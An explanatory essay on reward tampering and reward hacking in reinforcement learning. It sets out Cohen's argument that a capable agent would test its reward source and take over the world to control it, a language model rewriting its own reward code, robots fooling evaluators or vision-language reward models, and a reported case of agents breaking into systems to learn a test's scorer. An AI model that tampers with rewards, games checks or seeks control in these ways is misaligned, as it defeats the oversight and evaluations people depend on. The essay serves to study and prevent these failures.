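The premise about exploration is weakest early in training. Suppose the five-cell robot has a switch in cell 3 that makes the reward program output +5 and leaves the robot where it is. If the robot presses the switch by accident before it has learned anything, its estimate for pressing rises from 0 to 2.5 at a learning rate of 0.5. No other reward on the strip is above 1, so pressing will keep the highest estimate in cell 3. The robot will press again whenever it is in that cell and isn't exploring, and the estimate will climb towards 50. A robot that never pressed the switch would keep using the charger. Turner accepts that an early press would reinforce further presses, and he advises keeping the button out of reach until the agent can understand what pressing it would do.

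The last premise can also lead to tampering for a different reason. Turner quotes Quintin Pope, who developed the argument with him, as saying that an agent might seize the button only to stop anyone from changing its values. The agent would then be tampering with its reward to protect its goal of tidiness.

### Why a capable planner might tamper

In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) consider a different kind of agent, one that builds a model of the world and uses it to plan how to get as much reward as possible. They argue that such an agent can't tell from its rewards whether its designers wanted the thing the reward stood for or the sending of the reward itself, because every past reward is equally good evidence for both.

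In the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explains the argument with a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. A camera reads the number and sends it to the agent as its reward. The agent can hypothesise that its reward equals the number on the box, or that it equals the number the camera sees. Since the two numbers have always matched, the agent's experience doesn't favour either hypothesis.

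The agent can test whether its reward depends on the number the box displays or on what the camera sees by holding a piece of paper in front of the camera. If the box displays 0.3, the paper has 0.9 written on it and the agent receives 0.9, then the camera's view determines the reward. The agent would then get the most reward by controlling what the camera sees and preventing anyone from interfering. Cohen thinks a sufficiently capable agent would try to take over the world to secure that control.

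The argument depends on six assumptions:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about an unfamiliar environment, including the origin of its reward, at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it runs a test when the information is worth the cost.
3. It doesn't start with an overwhelming bias towards the hypothesis its designers intended.
4. Testing the hypotheses is cheap.
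5. Controlling the reward process is physically possible.
6. The agent is capable enough to succeed against people who try to stop it.

How likely the agent is to run the test depends on how far ahead it plans. Suppose it receives 0.3 per step, a test costs one step's reward, and controlling the camera would bring 1 on every later step. If p is the probability it gives to the camera hypothesis, testing is worthwhile when

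p × 0.7γ/(1 − γ) > 0.3

With a discount factor of 0.9, p has to be above about 4.8 per cent, but 0.4 per cent is enough if the discount factor is 0.99. An agent that counts only the next reward gains nothing from the information.

Cohen gives chess as a case where the assumption about bias fails. If a program sees only the board, wins and losses explain its rewards very simply. The alternative, that a computer on Earth evaluates the game and someone could interfere with it, is so much more complicated that it wouldn't be worth testing. Many current robots are probably in the same position. An arm whose state consists of joint angles and the position of a block can't even represent the camera hypothesis.

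Designers can also break an assumption on purpose. Cohen suggests an agent that cares only about reward within a short episode and spends that episode in a sealed room with its operator, so it gains nothing from controlling the world outside. Another of his proposed agents judges each plan by the worst outcome its plausible models predict, and asks a human mentor to act when every option looks bad. This resembles the cautious learning of Fonteneau and colleagues, but adds a mentor so the agent can still gain experience.

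### Where the two arguments conflict

Turner disputes Cohen's starting point by denying that training normally produces an agent that plans for reward. Cohen replies in *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* with the example of an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, each only 50 times. To do well, it has to find out early what earns reward in each game and then do more of it. Cohen concludes that an agent good at getting reward across many settings must be trying to get it. He adds that once this strategy has worked in games, the agent would also consider it elsewhere.

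Turner partly concedes this, writing that training on a wide range of tasks might strengthen reward-seeking, since reward is what the tasks have in common. He adds that the same training selects equally for agents that simply do each task. The video game argument is persuasive for agents that must infer new goals from reward while they operate. It applies less to a robot that learns one job and then runs with learning switched off, because that robot never needs to work out where its reward comes from.

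An agent with a correct hypothesis about reward also won't necessarily act on it. A person can believe that a drug would feel wonderful and still refuse to try it. Cohen answers that people are poor evidence because they aren't pure reinforcement learners. They are born with drives, such as sexual attraction, that past rewards can't explain, and he suspects that some of these drives suppress attempts to get pleasure without its usual cause. If he is right, a robot with only a reward signal would lack that protection, though one with Edelman's kind of built-in responses might have some of it.

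### Brain-like learners

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI systems that would learn the way brains do, takes a position between the two. Turner quotes him as saying that even experts sometimes talk sloppily about reinforcement learners planning to maximise future reward. In Byrnes's account, a brain-like learner judges a plan by the values that past rewards have attached to the plan's parts. The learner can predict that an experience would be highly rewarding and still not want it, because it has never had that experience and so has attached no value to it.

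But Byrnes expects a learner to come to value a reward button too. In *Reward Button Alignment* (2025), he compares the button to an addictive drug, because after a few presses a brain-like learner would want it pressed again. This conflicts with Turner's premise about what training builds up. If the rubbish robot can see the button, it sees a press just before every reward, and credit for the reward may go to the press as well as the tidying. Hiding the button or having a program give the reward would make that less likely.

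Byrnes also proposes that the reward in a brain can depend on what an animal is imagining or planning. An experiment that Barto describes makes this plausible. Mollenauer (1971) trained hungry rats to run down an alley for food, then tested some of them when they weren't hungry. These rats immediately ran more slowly, before they could learn that the food was now less rewarding. The five-cell robot's estimates couldn't change like that, because they change only after a new reward or a new prediction. One explanation is that the rats evaluated the food they expected against their present hunger. A robot built this way would use its reward function in planning as well as in training, so Turner's account, in which reward only changes the policy afterwards, would be incomplete.

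### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known evidence on what trained agents pursue comes from video games. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game with randomly generated levels. The agent starts at the left and gets a reward for reaching a coin, which in training was always at the far right. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agents still jumped over obstacles and avoided monsters, but they often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

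This is *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent competently pursues the wrong goal in new situations even though its training reward was correct. It is the same failure as on the swapped strip, except that the CoinRun agents could see the coin. Moving the coin in a small share of the training levels made the failure much less common.

In another game, agents had to collect keys to open chests, and only the chests brought a reward. Keys were scarce during training. When the researchers made keys plentiful and chests scarce, the agents kept collecting keys they had no use for. The agents had learned a high value estimate for keys in training because keys led to chests, and they treated keys as worth having for their own sake.

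These results strongly support Turner's premise that training selects for whatever accompanies reward. In the original levels, an agent that ran to the right earned as much as one that looked for coins. They also show why his conclusion isn't reassuring by itself, since an agent that doesn't pursue reward may not pursue the intended task either. The results have little bearing on Cohen's argument, because the agents had no access to the process that produced their reward and weren't learning from new rewards during testing, so they couldn't run an experiment like the one with the paper.

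*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) tested a way to prevent the failure. Suppose the coin is out of place in one training level in 1,000, and reaching it is worth 1. An agent that ignores coins and runs to the end loses only 0.001 per level on average, so ordinary training does little to correct it. But in that one level its *regret*, the gap between the best possible return and its own, is 1. Training that looks for levels with high regret will therefore select that level repeatedly. In grid worlds, agents trained on randomly chosen levels learned the wrong goal, while agents trained with regret-based methods were more robust, though not in every case. This also supports the same premise of Turner's, because the wrong goal became less common when training focused on levels where the two goals required different behavior.

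Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) tested tampering more directly in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*. They trained a language model on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious cheating, then gave it access to the code that computed its reward. The model rewrote the code in well under one per cent of trials, which counts against the idea that any trained agent will tamper as soon as it can. But it did so without having been trained to rewrite that code. It had also read about rewards before its reinforcement learning began, so it may already have contained computations about reward that training could strengthen. This makes Turner's second premise less secure for such a model, and Turner writes that he had not yet analysed this case. The trials were also too short to show what the kind of long-term planning agent Cohen describes would do.

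## How a misspecified reward goes wrong

A reward function is *misspecified* if the behaviour that scores highest on it is not the behaviour its designers wanted. A robot that learns to score highly without doing the intended task is *reward hacking*. Goal misgeneralisation can happen under a correct reward, but reward hacking requires a mistake in the reward. The mistake usually has one of four sources:

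- The reward measures a *proxy*, something easier to measure than the task, and the robot finds a way to raise the proxy without doing the task.
- The reward leaves out a cost that the designers care about.
- A sensor reports something false, or the robot can make it do so.
- The person or program that judges the robot's behaviour makes a mistake.

The bicycle that rode in circles and the Pepper robot that mostly waited both exploited a proxy reward. *Expectation Alignment* (2024) traces misspecification to designers' mistaken beliefs about the robot and their limited ability to predict what behavior a reward will produce.

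### The upside-down brick

In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a Lego brick and stack it on another. The arm made no progress when it was rewarded only for the finished stack, so they added smaller rewards of 0.125 for reaching the first brick and 0.25 for grasping it, alongside the reward of 1 for the stack. The program counted the brick as grasped once it was at least 3 centimetres above the table, a height they describe as "only possible if the arm is holding the brick".

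One version of a robot arm's grasping reward measured a brick's height from the wrong point. According to the AI company DeepMind (2020), that point was on the brick's bottom face. Turning the brick upside down puts that face on top, so the measured height rises although the brick is still on the table. The arm learned to flip the brick over and collect the reward.

The same project produced two other failures. In one, the arm learned a grip that made stacking impractical. In the other, it held on to the brick and never stacked it, because releasing it would have ended the grasping reward before the stacking reward arrived.

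Popov and colleagues also trained the arm without the extra rewards. They started each practice attempt at a random point along a successful attempt by an earlier controller, so the arm often began close to finishing. It learned the whole task from the stacking reward alone. This method removes the proxy, but it requires a person or a controller that can already do the task.

### A cost left out

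A reward can go wrong by leaving out a cost. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained a program to give insulin to a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. Every five minutes, the program read the patient's glucose level and chose a dose. Its reward depended only on health risk, but a patient with little money might care more about the total expected cost of insulin and hospital visits.

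Controllers with larger neural networks reduced the risk further but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so avoiding one visit saves enough to buy about 4,200 units. The larger controllers used so much extra insulin that their treatment cost more overall. A patient who could easily afford this treatment might still prefer it, so whether the reward is misspecified depends on whose preferences the designers are trying to serve.

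A walking robot has the same problem if its reward omits power use or joint wear. The robot then isn't penalized for the extra power and wear of walking faster, and a better learner will use more power to gain speed.

### False reports of success

A robot can report success when it has failed, even if it hasn't learned to deceive its sensors. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (2026) examined simulated episodes that the robot had reported as successes. In a transfer task, 238 of 500 (47.6 per cent) had failed, as had 159 of 500 (31.8 per cent) in an insertion task. The simulation varied the objects' positions and friction, so these rates may not apply to an ordinary workshop. But if designers used such reports as rewards, almost half the rewards in the transfer task would be for failures.

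How much harm these errors do depends on whether the robot's behaviour can make them more common. Suppose a robot can insert a peg carefully, which works 60 per cent of the time, or quickly, which works 40 per cent of the time. Its sensor detects every real success but also reports some failures as successes:

| Failures that the sensor reports as successes | Average reward, careful method | Average reward, quick method |
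|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 30% for both methods | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| None for the careful method, 90% for the quick one | 0.60 | 0.94 |

If the sensor makes errors at the same rate for both methods, the robot learns more slowly, but the careful method still has the higher reward. In the last row, the quick method often leaves the peg resting on the rim of the hole, where the sensor registers it as inserted. The robot then learns the quick method, even though it fails more often than the careful one.

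People can make the same kind of mistake when they judge a robot's behavior. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robot trained on human preference comparisons in joint work with DeepMind. The robot was supposed to grasp an object, but it placed its gripper between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The evaluators couldn't judge depth from a single viewpoint, so the researchers added thick white lines to the scene, which fixed this particular problem.

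### Why stronger learners can do worse

A weak learner may do the intended task simply because it hasn't found anything that scores better. Pan and colleagues tested this by giving learners more capability while keeping the mistake in the reward the same. They used four simulated environments and wrote nine proxy rewards, each paired with a "true" reward that the learner never received:

| Environment | Proxy reward | Did the true reward fall as networks grew? | Was the fall abrupt? |
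|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No | – |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed instead of journey time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near a merge | Yes | Yes |
| Covid-19 policy | Too little weight on health | No | – |
| Covid-19 policy | No political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid, an Atari game | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | – |
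| Riverraid | A penalty for shooting | No | – |
| Insulin dosing | Health risk instead of total cost | Yes | No |

They mainly varied the size of the neural networks, by a factor of 100 to 10,000 depending on the environment. They also varied the training time, the precision of the learner's actions and the quality of its observations. More capable learners often earned a higher proxy reward but a lower true reward. Five of the nine proxies failed as networks grew, four of them abruptly.

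In one traffic task, a neural network controlled some of the cars joining a busy road. Its designers wanted short journeys but rewarded high average speed. Smaller networks let their cars merge, which slowed the traffic a little, while larger networks stopped their cars on the slip road.

Stopping scores better because the average speed doesn't account for how long a car waits. Suppose 19 cars are on the main road and one is waiting to join. If it merges, all 20 travel at 20 metres per second. If it stays stopped, the other 19 travel at 25, and the average speed is 23.75 even with the stopped car included. When the car merges, each car takes 50 seconds to travel one kilometre. If it instead waits ten minutes before making the same trip at 25 metres per second, the average journey takes 70 seconds, including the wait. The proxy improves even though journeys take longer, so a designer watching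 only the average speed would think the larger network was better.

Pan and colleagues also checked whether the proxies had been bad from the start. In most cases, the proxy and true rewards were strongly positively correlated, even when the proxy failed. The correlation was higher for policies from the first one per cent of training than for fully trained ones. A designer who tested the reward early in training could therefore find that it agreed well with the task and still get a bad result later.

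Greater capability doesn't always do harm. When the proxy reward in Riverraid penalized shooting, larger networks shot less but steered better, so they survived longer and scored more points in the original game. The other Riverraid proxy also did not fail as networks grew, but with longer training the true reward rose at first and then fell. Pan and colleagues deliberately put errors in the proxies, so five failures out of nine is not an estimate of how often ordinary rewards fail.

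They then tried to detect the failures without using the true reward, by comparing a new policy's actions with those of a trusted one. Each of the three detectors they reported did poorly on at least one of five tests. A policy that differs from the trusted one may be a failure or an improvement, and the size of the difference doesn't show which.

### When a proxy cannot be hacked

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when designers could optimise a proxy without any risk of this kind. They call a proxy and a true reward *hackable* if there are two policies, A and B, for which

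proxy return of A > proxy return of B, but true return of A < true return of B

If no such pair exists, the proxy is *unhackable*, and a change that raises its return can never lower the true return. In one of their examples, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1 to its owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, cleaning the attic alone earns more proxy reward than cleaning the other two rooms, even though it is worth less to the owner. If the proxy rewards both the attic and the bedroom, it is unhackable, provided that the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. Any policy that does better on this proxy cleans at least one more of those two rooms, which offsets the loss of at most 1 from leaving the kitchen dirty.

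That guarantee disappears if the robot can act with probabilities:

| Policy | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Always clean the attic, never the kitchen | 1 | 1 |
| Clean the attic 90% of the time, always the kitchen | 0.9 | 1.9 |

The worse policy now scores higher on the proxy. Adjusting the probabilities can always make a loss in the attic small enough for a gain in the kitchen to outweigh it.

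Skalse and colleagues proved that this happens in general. If policies can choose actions at random, a proxy is unhackable over all policies only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same return. The proof relies on a policy's return being a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state. If two such sums rank policies even slightly differently, some small change in behaviour will raise one and lower the other. Considering only policies that are nearly the best on the proxy, or only those that rarely act at random, doesn't avoid the problem.

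Unhackable proxies do exist for a finite list of policies, such as the robot's eight ways of choosing which rooms to clean. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a condition in that theorem by requiring that the policies' visit counts not all lie on one line. With only two policies, for example, a proxy that distinguishes them must either agree with the true reward or reverse it. A robot controlled by a neural network can adjust its action probabilities continuously, so its policies rarely form a finite list.

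Under Skalse and colleagues' definition, a pair of rewards counts as hackable even if training would never reach either policy, so the theorem doesn't imply that a robot will find the bad behaviour. Partly for this reason, they call the definition "arguably too strict". *Correlated Proxies* (2024) suggests a looser one, which requires the proxy to be correlated with the true reward under a base policy, such as typical human driving. Reward hacking then occurs if optimising the proxy produces a policy with a lower true return than the base policy. Designers can apply this definition to a particular training run, but they still need a way to measure the true return.

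### Reward models that accept the wrong drawer

Recent robots often get their rewards from vision-language models that watch a recording and judge whether the task succeeded. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) tested 22 such models on 2,831 recordings of real robots and found none that was reliable across all tasks. In three simulated tasks, more accurate reward models tended to produce more successful policies, with a correlation of 0.83. They then trained their own reward models. On a real robot, the larger one, RoboReward-8B, led to better results than Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 but worse results than rewards from people.

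But overall accuracy can hide an error that training makes worse. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, trained a simulated arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. Its reward came from Robometer, a model that scores recordings of robots. Before training, the arm opened the middle drawer in 17.2 per cent of attempts. In another 14.1 per cent, it failed at the task but opened the upper drawer further. After training, both rates had risen by about the same amount:

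| Source of the reward | Change in success | Change in wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 points | +10.9 points |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 points | +11.6 points |
| The simulator's own record of the task | +13.9 points | +1.6 points |

The last row is a control, and its small rise in wrong-drawer failures could easily be chance. The control shows that the arm could learn the task without learning to open the wrong drawer, so the reward models were responsible for the extra failures.

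The effect also appeared on a real arm. Luo and colleagues took policies trained in simulation and ran them on a Franka Research 3, with 120 trials for each kind of reward. The original policy opened the wrong drawer in 8.3 per cent of trials. That rate rose to 24.2 per cent after training on Robometer and to 10 per cent after training on the simulator's record. Training on Robometer also raised the success rate from 10.8 to 17.5 per cent, so an engineer who checked only that rate would have missed the problem.

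Robometer seemed accurate because most failed attempts barely moved a drawer and were easy to recognise. Given a random success and a random failure, it scored the success higher about 85 per cent of the time. When the failure involved the wrong drawer, that fell to 54 per cent, little better than guessing. A separate version of the training used Robometer's success test to decide when to end each episode. On a set of drawer recordings, that test accepted 89 per cent of the wrong-drawer failures but only 73 per cent of the successes.

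Luo and colleagues explain the rise with a formula for learners that pay a penalty for moving away from their starting policy. The best policy for such a learner multiplies the original probability of each attempt by

exp(reward/β)

and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. A smaller β means a weaker penalty and a larger change. Treating every attempt in a group as having the group's average score, a β of 0.5 gives roughly the measured result:

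| Outcome | Share before training | Average score | Share predicted | Share measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17% | 0.64 | 30% | 27% |
| Wrong drawer | 14% | 0.61 | 23% | 25% |
| Other failure | 69% | 0.18 | 47% | 48% |

The reward model scores wrong-drawer attempts slightly below successes, but it scores both far above the other failures, so training makes both more common.

Whether the trained policy is better depends on how bad it is to open the wrong drawer. If a success is worth 1 and opening a wrong drawer carries no penalty, the policy has clearly improved. If the penalty is more than about 0.94, as it might be for a drawer full of knives, the policy is worse than before training, and the result counts as reward hacking even under the looser definition.

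Judges also make mistakes on a wider range of tasks. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,197 robot attempts from 14 public sources. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, had a *balanced accuracy* (the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures) of 0.77, where guessing scores 0.50. Judges did well when the result was clear from which object had moved, but no model scored above 0.60 on assembly tasks that depended on precise contact.

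In one recording of a real robot arm, the gripper never closed on some grapes. They seemed to be between its jaws from one camera, but two other cameras showed them still on the table. The judge received all three views and labeled the attempt a success. Nearly the same illusion fooled OpenAI's human evaluators in 2017, but this judge had the views needed to detect it. Navasardyan and colleagues noticed a tendency to answer "success" in unclear cases, but they base this on an informal reading of errors, mostly by one model. Their 13 models didn't include GPT-5.6 Terra, which made no mistakes in Fang and colleagues' test, so newer judges may do better.

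*Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) reports that paraphrasing an instruction can lead a vision-language model to give contradictory rewards for the same movement.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that software agents had broken into another company's systems during a test, and that they seemed to have done so mainly to find out how the test's scorer worked.

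### Treating the written reward as evidence

Designers usually repair a reward by trial and error, changing it until the robot behaves well. As Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) point out in *Active Inverse Reward Design*, this guarantees good behaviour only in the training environment. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) proposed that the robot should treat the written reward as evidence about what the designers want. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) explains that the method produces a probability distribution over possible true rewards, taking into account the environments for which the designers wrote the reward. In outline,

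P(true reward | written reward) ∝ P(written reward | true reward) × P(true reward)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The first factor on the right is large if the written reward leads to behaviour in those environments that would score highly under the true reward.

Suppose the designers of an office robot test it only on dry floors and write a reward of −0.1 for every step. In a new building, crossing a wet patch would save four steps, worth 0.4. The written reward doesn't mention water, so a robot that maximised it would cross. A robot using inverse reward design could consider two possible true rewards, one in which water is harmless and one in which crossing it carries a penalty of 10 for damage. Both fit the written reward equally well, because none of the tests involved water. If the robot gives the second a probability of 10 per cent, the expected penalty for crossing is 1, which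 is more than the 0.4 gained, so a robot that maximises expected reward takes the detour.

The 10 per cent comes from the designers' starting assumptions. The robot must also be able to tell wet floors from dry ones, and it may avoid harmless things that were missing from its tests, such as a new carpet. The method also assumes that the written reward works in the environment it was written for. Popov and colleagues' arm flipped the brick in its training environment, so under this method their mistaken reward could have counted as evidence that they wanted upside-down bricks.

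Giving the robot more evidence reduces some of these problems. In a method by Mindermann and colleagues, the robot asks its designer to compare reward functions and chooses the questions whose answers would be most informative. This did substantially better than the original method in test environments. In the divide-and-conquer method, designers write a separate reward for each environment, and the robot combines them. Neither method helps with situations that nobody thought to include.

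### Hard constraints

A hard constraint, like the earlier limit on a robot's collisions, can guard against a bad proxy. In the traffic task, designers could forbid the program from holding any car for more than a minute, however much a longer wait on the slip road would raise the average speed. But they would have to think of that rule in advance, and the robot would need to reliably measure what the rule forbids.

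A constraint can also forbid too much. Luo and colleagues tried setting the reward to zero whenever the arm moved an object that the instruction didn't name. This failed on the drawer task because successful attempts also nudged the other drawers and so lost their reward. To allow small nudges, someone would have to choose a limit for each task on how far a drawer may move.

### Several judges

If judges make different mistakes, a majority vote should correct some of them. Navasardyan and colleagues combined their three strongest models this way and got a balanced accuracy of 0.78, compared with 0.76 for the best model alone. On precise assembly, the vote scored only 0.55. Based on the models' individual scores, the vote would have reached about 0.83 overall if their mistakes had been independent. The models mostly failed on different recordings, but any two of them both failed on 24 to 30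 per cent of the recordings that at least one got wrong, compared with about 15 per cent expected from independent mistakes. Running three models also costs about three times as much.

Robometer and RoboReward-8B come from different research teams, but both gave high scores for opening the wrong drawer, so a vote between them would not have caught the error. Reward signals based on different evidence, such as camera video and readings from a force sensor in the gripper, are less likely to share a mistake than two based on the same video.

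Designers can also make one judge stricter. *VLAW* (2026) found that a vision-language model answered "yes" too often when asked for a yes or no. In a check on 40 hand-labelled attempts, accepting an attempt only if the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8 substantially reduced how many failures were accepted. A stricter threshold works only if failures have lower scores than successes. In the drawer task, RoboReward-8B gave successes and wrong-drawer failures the same average score, 0.95, so no threshold would separate them well.

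### Checking against human labels

Luo and colleagues recommend testing a reward model on the robot's own attempts before training starts:

1. Run the untrained policy many times. They used between 120 and 512 attempts.
2. Have a person or a simulator label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every attempt with the reward model.
4. Reject the model if wrong-object failures score higher on average than the attempts they could replace.

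For the drawer task, the last step makes a comparison with all attempts. In a second task, the arm had to stack a red cube but could pick up a decoy instead. It chose a cube mainly by position, so stacking the decoy took the place of stacking the red cube, and the comparison was therefore with successes alone. The check predicted that training would increase decoy stacks in one of three arrangements. They rose from 20 to 69 per cent of attempts in that arrangement and fell to zero in the other two.

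The check gave the right prediction in all nine studies where Luo and colleagues applied it, and they made seven of those predictions before training. A person would need to label at most about a tenth as many attempts as the 5,040 in a single training run. But the labels only cover failures that people have thought to look for and that the untrained robot already produces. If training leads to a new kind of behaviour, as it did when Popov and colleagues' arm flipped the brick, people can't tell from the original labels how the reward model will score it. They therefore also need to label new attempts during training.

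When a reward model fails the check, designers have to change the reward, because Luo and colleagues found that gentler training only slowed the rise in wrong-drawer failures. They changed it in simulation. After each attempt, their program puts every object that the instruction didn't name back where it started and gives Robometer newly rendered images. A wrongly opened drawer appears untouched in these images, so opening it earns no reward. Training on this reward raised success on the drawer task by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9 points, almost the same as training on the simulator's own record. On the real arm, policies trained this way opened the wrong drawer in 10.8 per cent of trials, compared with 24.2 per cent for the original Robometer reward.

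A robot that trains in a real kitchen can't return the other drawers to their places and film the attempt again, so its designers have to rely more on labels from people. Those labelers need a clear view of the result. With only the camera view that OpenAI's evaluators had in 2017, they could label an attempt as a successful grasp when the gripper was merely between the camera and the object.

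## Whether early lessons persist

A wrong reward probably does more harm early in training than later, but how much more depends on the kind of error. A false punishment can last indefinitely, because the robot stops taking the action and never finds out the punishment was wrong. A robot usually corrects a false reward, because it repeats the action and receives the true result. Neural networks can make early errors harder to remove, and a robot that builds new skills on old ones can carry an early error into them. However, later training often overwrites early behaviour, and many robots now start by imitating people, so rewards only adjust a policy they already have.

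### Avoidance stops the evidence

Suppose a robot can choose between two actions. The safe action always gives a reward of 0. The risky action gives +2 or −1 with equal chance, so its average reward is 0.5 and it is the better choice. The robot averages the rewards it has received from each action and always takes the action with the higher average. It starts with the risky action and stays with it if the averages are tied.

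Half of all such robots get −1 on their first try. Their average for the risky action is then −1, which is below 0, so they switch to the safe action for good. Only another try could change the average, and they never make one. Some robots that start with +2 also give up later, after a run of bad results. Let q be the chance that a robot's running total ever falls one point below its present level. Half the time, this happens on the next try. Otherwise the total rises by 2 and then has to fall by three points, so

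q = ½ + ½q³

The solution is 0.618, so about 62 per cent of the robots abandon the better action.

A person who has been burned by a hot stove may avoid every stove afterwards, including cold ones. Denrell and March (2001) call this the *hot stove effect* in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*. They show that any learning process that repeats successful actions is biased against risky and unfamiliar ones.

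A robot with a fixed learning rate does even worse. At a rate of 0.5, two results of −1 in a row always make the estimate negative, because even the highest possible estimate, 2, drops to 0.5 and then to −0.25. Two such results in a row occur within six tries on average, so every such robot eventually abandons the better action.

The same arithmetic shows when the timing of an error matters. Suppose an action always pays 0.5, the alternative pays 0, and a faulty sensor once reports −1:

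| Correct results before the false −1 | Average afterwards | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | Abandons the action |
| 1 | −0.25 | Abandons the action |
| 3 | 0.125 | Continues |
| 20 | 0.43 | Continues |

Three correct results are enough to protect the action from one false punishment only if the robot's estimates change less with each result as it gains experience. With a fixed learning rate of 0.5, a false punishment of −1 lowers even a well-established estimate from 0.5 to −0.25, so a late error does as much harm as an early one.

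A single false reward does much less harm. If an action's true reward is always −0.5 but the sensor reports +1 on the first try, the robot repeats the action, and the average recorded reward falls to 0.25, then 0, then −0.125. After three bad results, the robot stops. With the false punishment, it loses 0.5 in reward at every step for the rest of its life. This comparison assumes that the fault happens once and that the bad results don't break the robot. If the reward function scores the wrong behaviour highly every time, as in reward hacking, repeating the behaviour doesn't correct the error.

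### What exploration changes

A robot that keeps exploring can recover from a false or unlucky punishment. Suppose the robot with the risky action picks at random on one step in ten. Half of those picks are the risky action, so it still tries that action on 5 per cent of its steps. After a first result of −1, it needs 3.2 more tries on average, or about 65 steps, to bring the action's mean result back to 0 or above. However, it also keeps trying actions that really are bad.

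Retrying an action only occasionally after bad early results still leaves some bias against it. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, considers a learner that tries an option twice, then ten more times if the average result was good but only once more if it was bad. The option's true value is 0, and its results have a standard deviation of 1. Learners' final averages have a mean of −0.141, and about 59 per cent of them are below 0.

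The bias arises because later results dilute good first impressions more than bad ones. If the first two results average +1, ten further results bring the expected average down to 2/12, or 0.17. If the first two average −1, one further result brings the expected average only to −2/3. Noisier results make the bias larger, and further sampling gradually removes it. Denrell also proves that a similar bias arises in learners that give recent results more weight, as a robot with a fixed learning rate does.

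Another remedy is for the robot to try the risky action more times before comparing averages. With ten tries, the chance that the better action looks worse falls from 50 to 17 per cent, and with twenty, to 6 per cent. Denrell and March point out that slower learning also keeps the learner on poor options for longer. That may be acceptable if −1 stands for a dropped can, but not if it stands for a broken wheel.

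### Overfitting the first data

When estimates are stored in a table, correcting one leaves no trace of the error. A neural network stores all its estimates in shared weights, so what it learns first can affect how well it learns later. *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2022) uses the term *primacy bias* for a tendency to overfit early experiences, fitting them so closely that later learning suffers.

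Early lessons can persist partly because of the *replay buffer*, a store of past experiences from which the network trains on random samples. Older experiences have had more chances to be sampled. If the buffer keeps everything and each stored experience is equally likely to be chosen, then over a million steps of training, an experience from step 1,000 is sampled about ten times as often as one from step 500,000.

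To test an extreme case, Nikishin and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot to run, using an actor-critic method called SAC. They let it collect only 100 experiences, updated its networks 100,000 times on those, and then returned to normal training. After almost a million new experiences, the robot still hadn't recovered.

In a second experiment, the researchers updated the networks nine times per step throughout training, and the robot again did poorly. They then gave its stored experiences to an untrained copy, which learned quickly and approached the best possible performance. The data was good enough, but the first robot's networks could no longer learn from it.

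This suggested that periodically *resetting* the networks to random weights, while keeping the replay buffer, might help. On a set of simulated control tasks with a maximum score of 1,000, resetting every 200,000 steps raised SAC's typical score from 501 to 656. For DrQ, a method that learns from images, resetting the last layers raised it from 569 to 762. The uncertainty ranges overlap for SAC but not for DrQ. Performance usually recovered within a few thousand steps of each reset, but emptying the buffer as well did a lot of harm.

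Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios*, disagree that overfitting is the cause. They repeated the first experiment on an easier task, with 1,000 experiences and between 25,000 and 100,000 updates. More updates delayed learning, but the learner could eventually recover. During the updates, its value estimates grew far beyond any return it could receive. The network was therefore inaccurate even on the data it had seen, where an overfitted network should be accurate.

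Hussing and colleagues trace the problem to actions that the learner hadn't tried. The network overestimated how good some of them were, and training spread those errors to other estimates. A robot would ordinarily try an overrated action and find that it was worse than predicted, but this learner was collecting no new experience. When the researchers added a normalisation step that limited the size of the network's internal signals, the learner began to improve as soon as normal training resumed. They also saw estimates explode at arbitrary points in ordinary training with many updates per step, so the problem isn't confined to early training.

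The two teams used different tasks and different amounts of early data, which may explain why only one found recovery. Their results show that a network can learn badly from a small amount of correct early data. It's reasonable to expect false rewards in that data to make the learning worse, but neither team tested this.

### Noise and lost plasticity

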